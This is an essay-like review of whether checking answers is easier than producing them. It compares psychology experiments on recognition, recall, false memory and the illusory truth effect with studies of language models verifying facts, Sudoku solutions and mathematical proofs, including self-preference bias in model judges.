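A model may miss its own errors because they are hard for other models to see too, not because it is biased in its own favor. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's errors and better at catching its own. Gemini's errors may therefore have been the hardest to see. All three models were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

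A good checker can make up for much of the difference between a weak generator and a stronger one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 76% when GPT-4o filtered their answers. GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, largely disappeared when the generator was strong.

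## When recognition goes wrong in people and in models

A person or model checking an answer can reject a right one (a miss) or accept a wrong one (a false alarm). Misses are most revealing when the checker could have produced the answer, because they show that recognition isn't just recall without the search. False alarms are the greater danger in practice, since wrong answers can be as familiar as right ones.

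### Recalling a word after failing to recognize it

Tulving's students in 1968 missed about 10% of the words they could recall. Five years later, he and Thomson designed an experiment that made such misses common. The journal article *Encoding specificity revisited* (reposted in 2012) describes its four steps:

1. People studied pairs of words such as "whisky – WATER". Their task was to learn the capitalized word, and the instructions mentioned that the other word might help them later.
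2. They saw new words, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that each one brought to mind. For "lake", someone might write water, swim, cup, blue, fish and boat.
3. They went through their own lists and circled any words they thought they had studied.
4. They saw the original companion words, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the words that went with them.

People recognized only 24% of the studied words that they had written down themselves, but they recalled 63% when they saw the original companions. The two percentages have slightly different bases, because people could only circle words they had written. The result is still hard for generate-recognize theory to explain, because in steps 2 and 3 people did on paper what they supposedly do in their minds during recall, and this worked much less well than recall did.

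Tulving and Thomson's explanation is that "whisky" makes people think of water as a drink, while "lake" makes them think of it as something to swim in. The effect varied widely from word to word. People recognized "queen" and "stupid" more than half the time, but nobody recognized "water", "cold" or "light", although at least 13 people had written down each of them.

*Encoding specificity revisited* tested whether a change of meaning accounts for this variation. Sixty people studied words with a companion that was similar in meaning, opposite or unrelated. Later they wrote down associations to a new word that was either similar or opposite. The percentages show how many of the studied words they recognized among those they had written:

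| Companion during study | New word similar ("female") | New word opposite ("man") |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ("milkmaid – WOMAN") | 46% | 46% |
| Opposite ("groom – WOMAN") | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated ("floor – WOMAN") | 27% | 36% |

The researchers conclude that performance depends on both the change of meaning and how much meaning the companion adds when people first study the word. If only the change of meaning mattered, people should have done well in the top left and middle right cells and badly in the other two cells of the first two rows, but they did badly in only one of those two.

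The experiments do not show that recall is generally easier than recognition. Tulving expected that without the companion words, his students in 1968 would have recalled fewer words than they recognized. Recognition failure can also occur when people recognize more words overall than they recall, as long as they recall some words they failed to recognize.

### How closely recognition and recall go together

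Suppose we know that someone can recall a word. Under strict generate-recognize theory, they are certain to recognize it. If recall and recognition were unrelated, they would be no more likely to recognize it than any other word. In 1975, Tulving and Sandra Wiseman collected results from 40 conditions in 12 experiments and found a pattern between these extremes:

P(recognized, if recalled) = P(recognized) + 0.5 × P(recognized) × [1 − P(recognized)].

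| Words recognized overall | Recalled words recognized, if unrelated | By the Tulving-Wiseman formula | By strict generate-recognize theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The formula's predictions are much closer to what we would see if recognition and recall were unrelated than to what the strict theory predicts. Some researchers thought it fitted the data so well that it should be called a psychological law, but it has known exceptions. *A multinomial modeling analysis of the recognition-failure paradigm* (Riefer and Batchelder, 1995) describes two kinds. One occurs when people barely connect the paired words while studying them, and the other when the recall cue contains much of the same information as the answer.

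Douglas Hintzman argued that the good fit was a statistical artifact. When people recall more words than they recognize, the two rates limit the share of recalled words that can also have been recognized. If people recognize 24% of the words and recall 63%, that share must lie between zero and 38% (24 divided by 63), so the formula's prediction of 33% is bound to look fairly accurate. According to the rejoinder *Mathematical constraints and the Tulving-Wiseman law* (1993), Hintzman also thought these limits explained the exceptions, which he expected where the limits are looser, such as when recall is low.

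His other objection was that pooling easy and hard words can create a relationship between recognition and recall that doesn't exist within either group. For example, suppose people recognize 75% of the easy words and 25% of the hard ones, and recall the same percentages, with recognition and recall unrelated within each group. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard words, people recognize half of all the words but 62.5% of the ones they recall. The formula gives exactly 62.5%, even though recognition and recall are related here only through the difficulty of the words.

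Hayman and Tulving (1989), in *Contingent Dissociation Between Recognition and Fragment Completion*, reply that Hintzman had shown only what might happen. They say their laboratory had often analyzed subsets of its data and had never reached a different conclusion than it did from the full data.

Humphreys and Bowyer object that a recognition test shows people the words again, which may help them recall those words a few minutes later. They consider it fruitless to explain the formula until someone corrects the data for this effect. Hayman and Tulving partly addressed the problem by giving two groups the same recognition test and then the same word fragments, with some letters missing. One group used the fragments to recall studied words, and the other completed them with the first word that came to mind. Recognition was more closely related to recall than to completion. Both groups had taken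 the same recognition test, so its aftereffects can't easily explain the difference.

The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. Riefer and Batchelder examined 253 sets of results that other researchers had classed as fitting it, and 35% deviated significantly, where chance would produce about 5%. They also rewrote the formula in an equivalent form, in which the recall rate for recognized words exceeds the rate for unrecognized words by half the overall recall rate. In the usual graph, the formula appears to explain 92% of the variation between experiments, but in the equivalent form it explains less than 6%.

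None of this makes the strict version of generate-recognize theory tenable, but it leaves uncertain exactly how much recognition and recall depend on each other. Riefer and Batchelder wrote that most theorists had abandoned the theory by 1995. Weaker versions survive with amendments like Anderson and Bower's.

### Famous names without a study list

In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, Muter (1978) found that people can fail to recognize names they can recall from general knowledge, just as they can with words from a studied list. The result with general knowledge is more clearly relevant to verification, which concerns what is true. The 54 students in the experiment studied nothing beforehand. They saw 32 surnames and circled those of people who had been famous before 1950. Half the names belonged to someone in the dictionary, and the other half, such as Walker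 and Ferguson, were not listed there. The students then tried to complete the famous names from a first name and a short description. Someone might pass over "Cooper" in the first test but easily complete "James Fenimore ___" in the second.

The students had not circled 53% of the names they later recalled, and they recalled significantly more names than they had recognized. Muter's results suggest that caution about circling names doesn't explain this, because the students circled 9% of the names that were not in the dictionary and made fewer than half as many errors of this kind in recall. No student reported recognizing a name but leaving it uncircled because the person didn't seem famous enough.

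A general readiness to say no is thus an unlikely explanation, but the two tests involved rather different tasks. Thousands of people who are not famous are named "Cooper", so to circle the name, a student had to search memory for the right Cooper unprompted. Recognizing an item can therefore require a search too, and here that search may have been harder than the one in the recall test.

The human evidence has limited implications for language models because the recognition tests in Tulving and Thomson's experiment and in Muter's left out the cue that made recall succeed, whereas a model verifying an answer normally sees the question and the candidate together. An equivalent test would have asked Muter's students whether the novelist James Fenimore Cooper was famous, and few who could complete the name would have said no. A model should therefore rarely fail to recognize an answer it could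 recall, unless the candidate makes the question a worse cue. That can happen, as when the names shown to Lin and colleagues' models led them to choose wrongly even though they could recall the right name from the description alone.

### A memory test for Mistral 7B

Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, tested Mistral 7B, a small open model of the time, with a different Tulving experiment from the 1973 one. The model received a list of 48 common words and then 32 cue words. Eight cues came from the list, eight were strongly associated with words on it, eight rhymed with words on it, and eight were unrelated. In the recognition test, the model judged whether each cue was on the list. In the recall test, it had to name a word from the list that the cue brought to mind. If the cue was itself on the list, the model had to repeat it.

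Chauvet ran each test in two ways. In the immediate version, every prompt contained the list and the question together. In the delayed version, the list came at the start of a conversation and the questions followed. The table gives the immediate result first and the delayed result second, with Tulving's results for people alongside:

| Cue word | People: "on the list" | Model: "on the list" | People: recalled a list word | Model: recalled a list word |
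|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the list | 78%, 71% | 100%, 46% | 69%, 60% | 46%, 0% |
| Associated | 15%, 20% | 0%, 47% | 54%, 37% | 49%, 40% |
| Rhyming | 9%, 15% | 0%, 50% | 20%, 31% | 18%, 1% |
| Unrelated | 8%, 18% | 0%, 41% | 4%, 2% | 8%, 0% |

With the list in the same prompt, the model recognized every word and made no false alarms, which is closer to looking words up than to remembering them. In the delayed version, it answered yes to nearly half of the cues of each kind, so its answers gave almost no information about which words were on the list. But it produced a list word for 40% of the associated cues, slightly more than people did, so it seemed able to recall words that it could not recognize.

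More likely, the model was not remembering the list at all. A model that has learned from ordinary text to connect "lake" with "water" may answer "water" even if it has not been shown a list. In the delayed version, when Chauvet asked for the first word, the second word and so on, the model answered from some other list, which in one run was all fruit. Chauvet suggests that associations from training outweighed the list, possibly because of limited context length. Asking for associations without presenting a list would show how much of the 40% came from training.

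The study also compares overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the model recalled any particular word it had rejected. Even a clear result would concern a list in the prompt, whereas verifying facts depends on what the model has stored in its parameters.

### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim that models fail to recognize what they can produce. They propose that models learn to generate expert-looking work without the understanding that people need to produce it. They hypothesize that if a model and a person are equally good at generating, the person will be better at understanding.

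"The Generative AI Paradox" reports tests of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. In one version of each task, the models wrote a response and paid raters judged whether it was correct. In the other, the models chose the reference answer from several candidates. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at generating answers and worse than they did at choosing them, and on seven sets both models did.

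The models' accuracy depended heavily on the wrong candidates. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the wrong summaries were about something else, but 19% when they contained subtle errors. People's accuracy stayed high. If there were fewer than five summaries to choose from, 19% would be worse than guessing, which would mean that the subtle errors made GPT-4 more likely to choose a summary. A similar change in the wrong candidates lowered the image model OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching pictures to captions from 100% to about 69%.

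The researchers also asked models questions about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years saving and "sketching designs" for a house. When asked how many sketched designs the story mentioned, it answered that there was only one. The researchers used only generations that people had judged correct, so bad stories did not cause the errors. They assumed, without testing it, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

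In these experiments, choosing among candidates is recognition in the broad sense that the model sees an answer and judges it. It reveals little about memory, though, because the article that a summary has to match is in the prompt, and so is the story about the house. A model that miscounts the designs in its story has failed at reading or reasoning, since it wasn't asked whether anything it wrote is correct.

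The two scores are also hard to compare. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a model asked to write one can produce whichever comes easily. In the choice test, it has to distinguish one particular summary from alternatives designed to mislead it. The generation score also depends on the raters, who often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant. If elegance also led the raters to mark incorrect responses as correct, these false alarms raised the models' generation scores.

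A model can be worse than people at verifying and still verify better than it generates. In the image experiments, CLIP and OpenCLIP matched pictures to captions more accurately than the image generators produced pictures, as the ordinary recognition advantage predicts. The models were worse than people at choosing, which was enough to fit the hypothesis. West and colleagues' results are thus compatible with those of Davidson and colleagues, who compared models with themselves. West and colleagues tested GPT-4 and older systems, so we can infer little from their error rates about the models of late 2026.

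### Do models reject answers they can produce?

The proper counterpart of recognition failure in a language model is generating the right answer and then rejecting it when asked about it. Average accuracy on each task can't establish how often this happens. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 generated 50% of the scores correctly, and it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected the other 20%. If it couldn't generate any of the scores it rejected, it had no recognition failures. If it could generate all of them, it failed to recognize 40% of the scores it could recall. If recall and recognition were independent, the figure would be 20%.

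To find out which is true, researchers would have to compare the two replies game by game, as psychologists have done with words since the 1960s. They would also need to ask each question several times. Suppose a model generates the right answer 90% of the time and accepts it 90% of the time, on every question. In a single round of testing, it would reject about a tenth of the right answers it had just produced. Those rejections would come from randomness in its replies rather than a consistent failure on particular questions.

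Wording needs the same care, so Davidson and colleagues asked their verification questions in two ways. If a model rejected its own answer under one wording and accepted it under the other, the problem would be the question format. Rejections would resemble what Tulving and Thomson found only if they persisted across changes of wording and repeated sampling. Researchers could then ask what the candidate answer adds to the prompt that makes the fact harder to retrieve.

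### How people come to accept what is false

People can also recognize things they never saw. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had people study lists of words that were all associated with a word missing from the list. One list included bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, but not "sleep". People recalled the missing words 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second. In a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as the words that had been on the lists.

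The error appears in both recall and recognition, so recognition did not protect against it. If "sleep" comes to mind during recall because everything on the list is related to it, it will seem right during the check for the same reason. Checking what a search produces helps little when the search and the check depend on the same associations.

Repetition alone can make statements more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students judge 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and rate their confidence that each one was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements on which few students would have known the answers. Similar experiments use true statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and false ones such as "The capybara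 is the largest of the marsupials". The average rating of statements that appeared in all three sessions rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements did not change. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to process when they have met it before, and take that ease as a sign that it is true. Most statements that people hear repeatedly are true, so familiarity is some evidence of truth. Familiarity misleads when it has another source, such as an experimenter who has shown the same false statement three times.

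Signal detection theory can be used to estimate this harm. Suppose a person with a d' of 1.5 accepts 77% of true statements and 23% of false ones. If repetition adds 0.5 to the strength of every statement, they will accept 89% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Their accuracy in a forced choice between a true and a false statement stays at 86%, because both gained equally. But if repetition strengthens only the false statements, as with a popular misconception, d' falls to 1.0 and forced-choice accuracy drops to 76%.

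Familiarity with an object doesn't guarantee knowledge of its details. In 1979, Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed Americans drawings of 15 versions of a penny and asked which was the real one. A little over 40% chose correctly, according to iceman's *how well do you know the penny*. Most people chose wrong despite handling pennies constantly, but guessing would give only 7%, and 40% corresponds to a d' of nearly 1.5. If the wrong designs were all equally tempting, the same people would be right about 86% of the time when choosing between the real penny and a single wrong one.

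The study's interpretation is that people remember an object's visual details only as far as those details are useful. People can tell a penny from other coins by its color and size, without knowing which way the portrait faces. All 15 drawings looked like pennies, so familiarity could not distinguish them. A wrong answer to a factual question can be similarly hard to tell from the correct one if it has the right form and mentions the right sort of person or place.

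### Judges that prefer familiar text

The nearest thing to familiarity in a language model is the probability it assigns to a text. Some models used as judges favor their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. They trained models to be better or worse at identifying their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favored its own summaries.

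A model may favor its own answers without recognizing them as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with human ones, taking into account how probable the judging model found each text. The models rated probable texts more favorably than people did, whether or not the models had written them. This suggests that a model favors its own answers because it finds them probable, and that it would favor similar text by anyone else.

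A model's preference for its own answers can also be justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified preference from bias by using questions with checkable answers. Much of the preference in capable models was justified. But the models also favored their own answers when these were wrong, and in those cases the stronger models were more biased. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful bias.

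This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about accurate models and their own errors. But GPT-5 caught its own mistakes in mathematics more readily than it caught Gemini's, so something besides familiarity evidently affects a judge's verdict.

Models can also become more likely to accept a statement simply because they have seen it recently. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) repeated the illusory truth experiment with 1,000 people and 1,000 model-simulated participants. Both groups rated a statement as more true if they had earlier rated it for something else, such as how interesting it was. The match is striking but hard to interpret. A model trained on human writing might reproduce a human bias without anything like a feeling of ease, and the repeated statement was still in its prompt, where it might have served as evidence.

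### Is familiarity the cause?

With people, experimenters can randomly choose which statements to repeat. The difference in belief between repeated and new statements must then come from the repetition, though not necessarily from a feeling of familiarity. Bacon (1979) found that people rated statements as more credible when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. This fits the familiarity explanation, but people could also assume they have seen a statement before because it strikes them as true.

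Experiments on false fame can distinguish recollection from familiarity because the two lead to opposite judgments. People read a list of names after learning that none of them belonged to anyone famous. Those who later remember that a name was on the list have a reason to reject it, but those who have forgotten the list may mistake the name's familiarity for fame. Soon after reading the list, people are good at rejecting the names on it. A day later, they are more likely to call those names famous than other unknown names, which shows that they are relying on familiarity.

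Much of the evidence on model judges is correlational. Probable statements are more often true than improbable ones, an assumption behind Kalai and colleagues' classifier, so even a judge that assessed truth perfectly would tend to approve of probable text. Researchers can remove this confound by comparing only wrong answers. If a judge still accepts probable answers more often than improbable ones, their truth can't be the reason.

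It is still unclear whether the judge responds to the probability itself or to something that goes with it. "London" is a more probable wrong answer than "Banana" to a question about the capital of France, but it is also a city and a capital. A researcher could word the same false statement in several ways, some much more probable than others, and see whether the verdict changes. If it did, the content could not explain the difference, but the clarity of the wording might, since awkward wordings may be harder to understand. Using two judge models would address this problem. If wording A is more probable for one model and wording B for the other, and each model more readily accepts the wording that is more probable for it, then a difference in clarity alone can't explain both results.

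The most direct test would be a version of the false fame experiment for models. Researchers could invent statements, choose at random how many times each one appears in the training text, and clearly label it false every time. A model that learned from the denials should reject a statement more firmly the more often it appeared. If the model instead accepted the statements more often as they were repeated, repetition would be outweighing the denials, much as a name read on a list of unknown people can seem famous the next day. The experiment would also need a comparison group of statements repeated equally often without the denials, because accepting those may be a sensible inference. A model has little evidence about the world beyond its training text, and a claim that appears there many times without contradiction is usually true.

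## Answers that are worked out, not remembered

A new proof isn't in the training text, so it can't have become familiar through repetition. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Nobody who checked that disproof could have recognized it from memory. The same is true of the solution to a new program or puzzle. Checking may well be easier than solving in these cases, but not because a stored answer is easier to recognize than to recall.

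### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes, and expect checking to be easier for a different reason in each:

| Gap | Why checking should be easier | Objective score? | Source in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Recognition is easier than recall, and a boundary between right and wrong is easier to learn than the full distribution of questions and answers | Yes | Particular passages |
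| Computational | Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check | Yes | Many scattered examples |
| Aesthetic | People and models can prefer work that they could not produce | No | Probably even more scattered |

The computational reason comes from the P versus NP question, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems, finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but nobody has proved this for the problems at the center of the question, which include Sudoku on ever larger grids. The question is also about how the time grows with the problem's size, so it implies little about any one small puzzle.

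Davidson and colleagues give examples of the aesthetic gap but don't explain it. People can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it, and models sometimes choose a stronger model's output over their own. Such judgments may depend on memory of earlier reading, but researchers can't count misses and false alarms without an agreed right answer.

### Checking a finished Sudoku

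A 4 by 4 Sudoku has four rows, four columns and four 2 by 2 boxes, each of which must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once. The puzzle on the left has twelve empty cells and only one solution, shown on the right. Lu and colleagues used the same finished grid to show models how to format an answer.

```
Puzzle         Solution
1 _ | _ _      1 2 | 3 4
_ _ | _ 2      3 4 | 1 2
----+----      ----+----
_ 3 | _ _      2 3 | 4 1
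_ _ | 2 _      4 1 | 2 3
```

Checking the solution means confirming that each row, column and box contains every number once, and that the four original numbers are still in place. These 16 checks can be done in any order.

There are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, ways to fill the puzzle's twelve empty cells with four numbers, but a good solver doesn't try them all. One place to start is the top-left box, which needs a 2. It can't go in the second row, which already has a 2, and the 1 fills one of the two remaining cells, so the 2 goes next to it. The bottom-left box also needs a 2, and similar reasoning puts it beside the 3. That leaves 1 and 4 for the bottom of the box, and because the first column already has a 1 at the top, the 4 goes in the corner. The rest of the grid can be filled in the same way, without guessing.

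For someone who reasons this well, 16 checks take almost as much work as 12 placements. But the solver has to find the right order, and an early mistake ruins the later placements, while the checks don't depend on each other.

The checker doesn't need to have seen the grid before. They have to know the rules and keep a few numbers in mind, but everything else is on the page. In a recognition test, by contrast, nothing about the word "tiger" shows whether it was on the list. Familiarity would be a poor substitute for the checks. If someone swaps the 3 and the 4 in the top row, the grid looks as much like a Sudoku as before, and every row, box and original number still passes, but the last two columns fail.

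Only 288 finished 4 by 4 grids obey the rules, so a model could learn them all and recognize a valid one without doing most of these checks. The ordinary 9 by 9 Sudoku has more than 10²¹ valid grids, far too many to learn.

### Which models gain from checking

Song and colleagues tested whether models could improve their accuracy on 288 puzzles of the 4 by 4 kind by filtering their own answers. The models reasoned in writing both when they solved and when they checked. The results for the Qwen-2 family were:

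| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gain from filtering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to 26%. The only other models with substantial gains were of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

The smaller models failed only partly because they had few right answers to choose from. If we pool all the answers, the largest model's gain implies that it kept right grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. At that ratio, the 7B model would have gained about five points, but it gained nothing, so it apparently couldn't tell right grids from wrong ones. Even the largest model was a poor checker, because about three quarters of the grids it kept were wrong, and a short computer program could have rejected every wrong one.

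Taken strictly, the memory analogy makes no prediction about answers that have to be worked out, because there is no stored answer to search for. In a looser version, checking helps by avoiding any kind of search, but then the small models should have improved too. Neither version explains why Qwen-2 72B improved so much on puzzles but barely at all on factual questions, where the analogy should fit best.

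Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that models probably saw far more checking of mathematics than of Sudokus in training. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Later work supports the idea that practice matters. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on only 9 by 9 Sudoku or only multiplication. A rule-based program labeled the models' steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict the labels. Redoing the steps they judged wrong improved accuracy on hard problems for the models with 4 and 16 million parameters, but not reliably for those with one million. The best 4-million-parameter Sudoku model did as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. The Sudoku model has 18,000 times fewer parameters than Qwen-2 72B, so a model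 doesn't need to be large to check Sudokus, at least if it does nothing else.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found something similar in small general-purpose models. Training them only to judge their own mathematics solutions improved their ability to solve problems about as much as training them to solve problems did. But training them to solve problems did not make them correspondingly better at judging solutions, so being able to work out an answer evidently doesn't guarantee being able to check one.

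It is less clear whether small general-purpose models now gain from checking their own Sudoku solutions. Lu and colleagues tested nine tasks, and 9 by 9 Sudoku was among the four that benefited most from checking. They report gains by task and by model size, but not by model size on Sudoku alone. They also found that the strongest model families gain little from checking themselves, but that result is an average over all nine tasks.

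The Sudokus in that study had only 12 of their 81 cells left to fill, while a full check covers all 27 rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains on Sudoku to the difference in how solving and checking times grow with puzzle size, but checking is not obviously less work than solving on puzzles this easy.

A reliable check would help a lot on harder puzzles. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trained five variants of a model to solve 4 by 4 Sudokus with 12 empty cells, like the one above. At least one variant was right on 80% of the puzzles, but all five were right on only 6%, and exactly one was right on 44%. Picking one of the five answers at random would therefore succeed between 27% and 39% of the time. Someone who applied the 16 checks to each answer would succeed 80% of the time. The study tested only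 solving, so it doesn't show whether the model could pick out the correct answer itself.

### Why the number of steps matters

Checking can add more to a worked-out answer than to a remembered one because a worked-out answer has more places to go wrong. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and any wrong step makes the result wrong. The whole solution is right only 12% of the time. Suppose the solver then checks each step and redoes it until it passes. If the check passes 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones, a step that passes is right 96% of the time, and the whole solution is right 48% of the time. For a single step, such as naming a capital, the same check would raise accuracy only from 90% to 96%.

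Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem of this kind with unlimited retries, checking helps whenever the checker accepts right steps more often than wrong ones, so even a quite weak checker can help. However, doing better than chance may be harder on some problems than on others. A wrong number in a Sudoku eventually breaks a visible rule, whereas a wrong digit in a multiplication can look normal until someone recalculates it. Yu and colleagues found that letting the models return to earlier steps helped further in Sudoku but not in multiplication.

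### Questions that mix memory and calculation

Many questions require both remembering and working out. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 solves x³ − 2x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Without the options, test-takers have to know or discover a way to solve the equation. With them, they can substitute each number until they find that 3 works, because 27 − 18 − 15 + 6 = 0. They need to remember the rules of arithmetic and perhaps that 3³ is 27, but the options don't help them remember the answer. Substituting also shows when none of the options is right. Better scores with answer choices are therefore weak evidence of recognition in any subject where test-takers can try out the options.

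Factual questions can have several steps too. To judge whether Dodoma is the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands, a person has to remember that the mountain is in Tanzania and that Dodoma is Tanzania's capital, and then combine the two facts. Seeing the name "Dodoma" may help with the second fact, as seeing the right answer does in a recognition test, but not with the first. Some yes/no questions contain no such cue. "Was Mozart born before Napoleon?" has the form of a recognition question, but most people have to recall two dates and compare them. Davidson and colleagues left multi-step facts out of their experiments because such facts mix memory with reasoning.

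A proposed diagnosis is a harder case. Suppose a doctor wonders whether a tired patient who always feels cold has an underactive thyroid. The doctor can remember the symptoms of the condition and perhaps earlier patients like this one, but also has to weigh how common the condition is. To use invented numbers, if one tired patient in 50 has it, and 90% of those with it and 20% of those without it feel cold, this patient has only about an 8% chance of having it, although the symptoms fit. To judge the diagnosis well, the doctor must also think of other conditions that could explain the symptoms. The proposed diagnosis doesn't include these, so checking it also requires recall.

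### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar problems

A defender of the analogy could reply that experts don't check everything from scratch. In the 1970s, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. A master reproduced far more of a position from a real game than a beginner did, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. The master had apparently learned to recognize familiar groups of pieces. A mathematician may likewise notice a hidden division by zero at a glance, and a model that has read many flawed proofs may have learned what common errors look like. Even a new proof can consist mostly of familiar kinds of steps, so checking it may involve recognition.

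This is a good reply, but the chess experiment doesn't show that recognizing a pattern is enough to judge a move. A familiar attack can fail because one pawn is on a different square. Recognition may suggest which move to examine, but the player still has to calculate whether it works.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of four small models to see how they check a sum. They gave the models short word problems with worked answers, some of which contained an error, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models had to judge immediately whether the answer was valid. To score on an item, a model had to reject the faulty version and accept the correct one. Three models did so at least 86% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B did so about 60% of the time.

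All four models struggled badly when the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right on only 12% of these items, although every model got the sums right when asked for the result. The researchers traced the problem to components in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the two places. The correct sum appears only in higher layers, too late for the comparison. When the researchers copied information from a high layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back to a low one, its accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

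So these models compared two numbers on the page instead of recalculating or recognizing a familiar kind of error. That is a bad way to check a sum, although it works well for a Sudoku. Models that can write out the calculation before judging may do much better.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that familiar-looking reasoning can mislead a checker. It reports that models trained to score reasoning steps often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which right steps outnumber wrong ones, an imbalance that would also produce a simple bias toward accepting steps.

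Sun's own experiment used 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Sun then had the model write out every step in detail and account for each fact the step relied on. This time it rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. One of those three relied on an unstated property that specialists take for granted, so familiarity with the field would have made the model more accurate in that case. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may only reflect greater caution.

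Checking a difficult proof may also require solving part of the problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and had models grade 48 of the solutions. The best model's agreement with expert grades, measured by a form of kappa, was 0.53. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models did somewhat better but stayed below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reference solution, since without one a model has to derive a solution before it can grade a proof. That is plausible, but the marking scheme may also have helped, because it listed how many points each part of a proof was worth.

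### Telling recognition from rechecking

Changing the rules can show whether a model recognizes valid work or rechecks it. Suppose the two long diagonals of the Sudoku must also contain four different numbers. The solution above now fails, because each diagonal contains two 4s. A model that applies the rules should now reject the solution, while one that judges by whether the grid looks valid should still accept it. Replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols would test the same thing by making the grid unfamiliar without changing whether it is correct.

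Comparing how well models check their own proofs and other models' proofs is less informative. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. If a familiar style made errors harder to see, both models should have done worse on their own proofs, but only o3 did. Its lower score on its own proofs could also mean that it had trouble with the same points when solving and when checking, whether or not it recalculated.

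A model may also combine the two methods, using recognition to find suspicious steps and recalculating only those. It would then catch common types of error more often than rare ones. Researchers could test for this by planting common and rare errors that are equally easy to find by recalculation. A model that rechecks every step should catch both types equally often.
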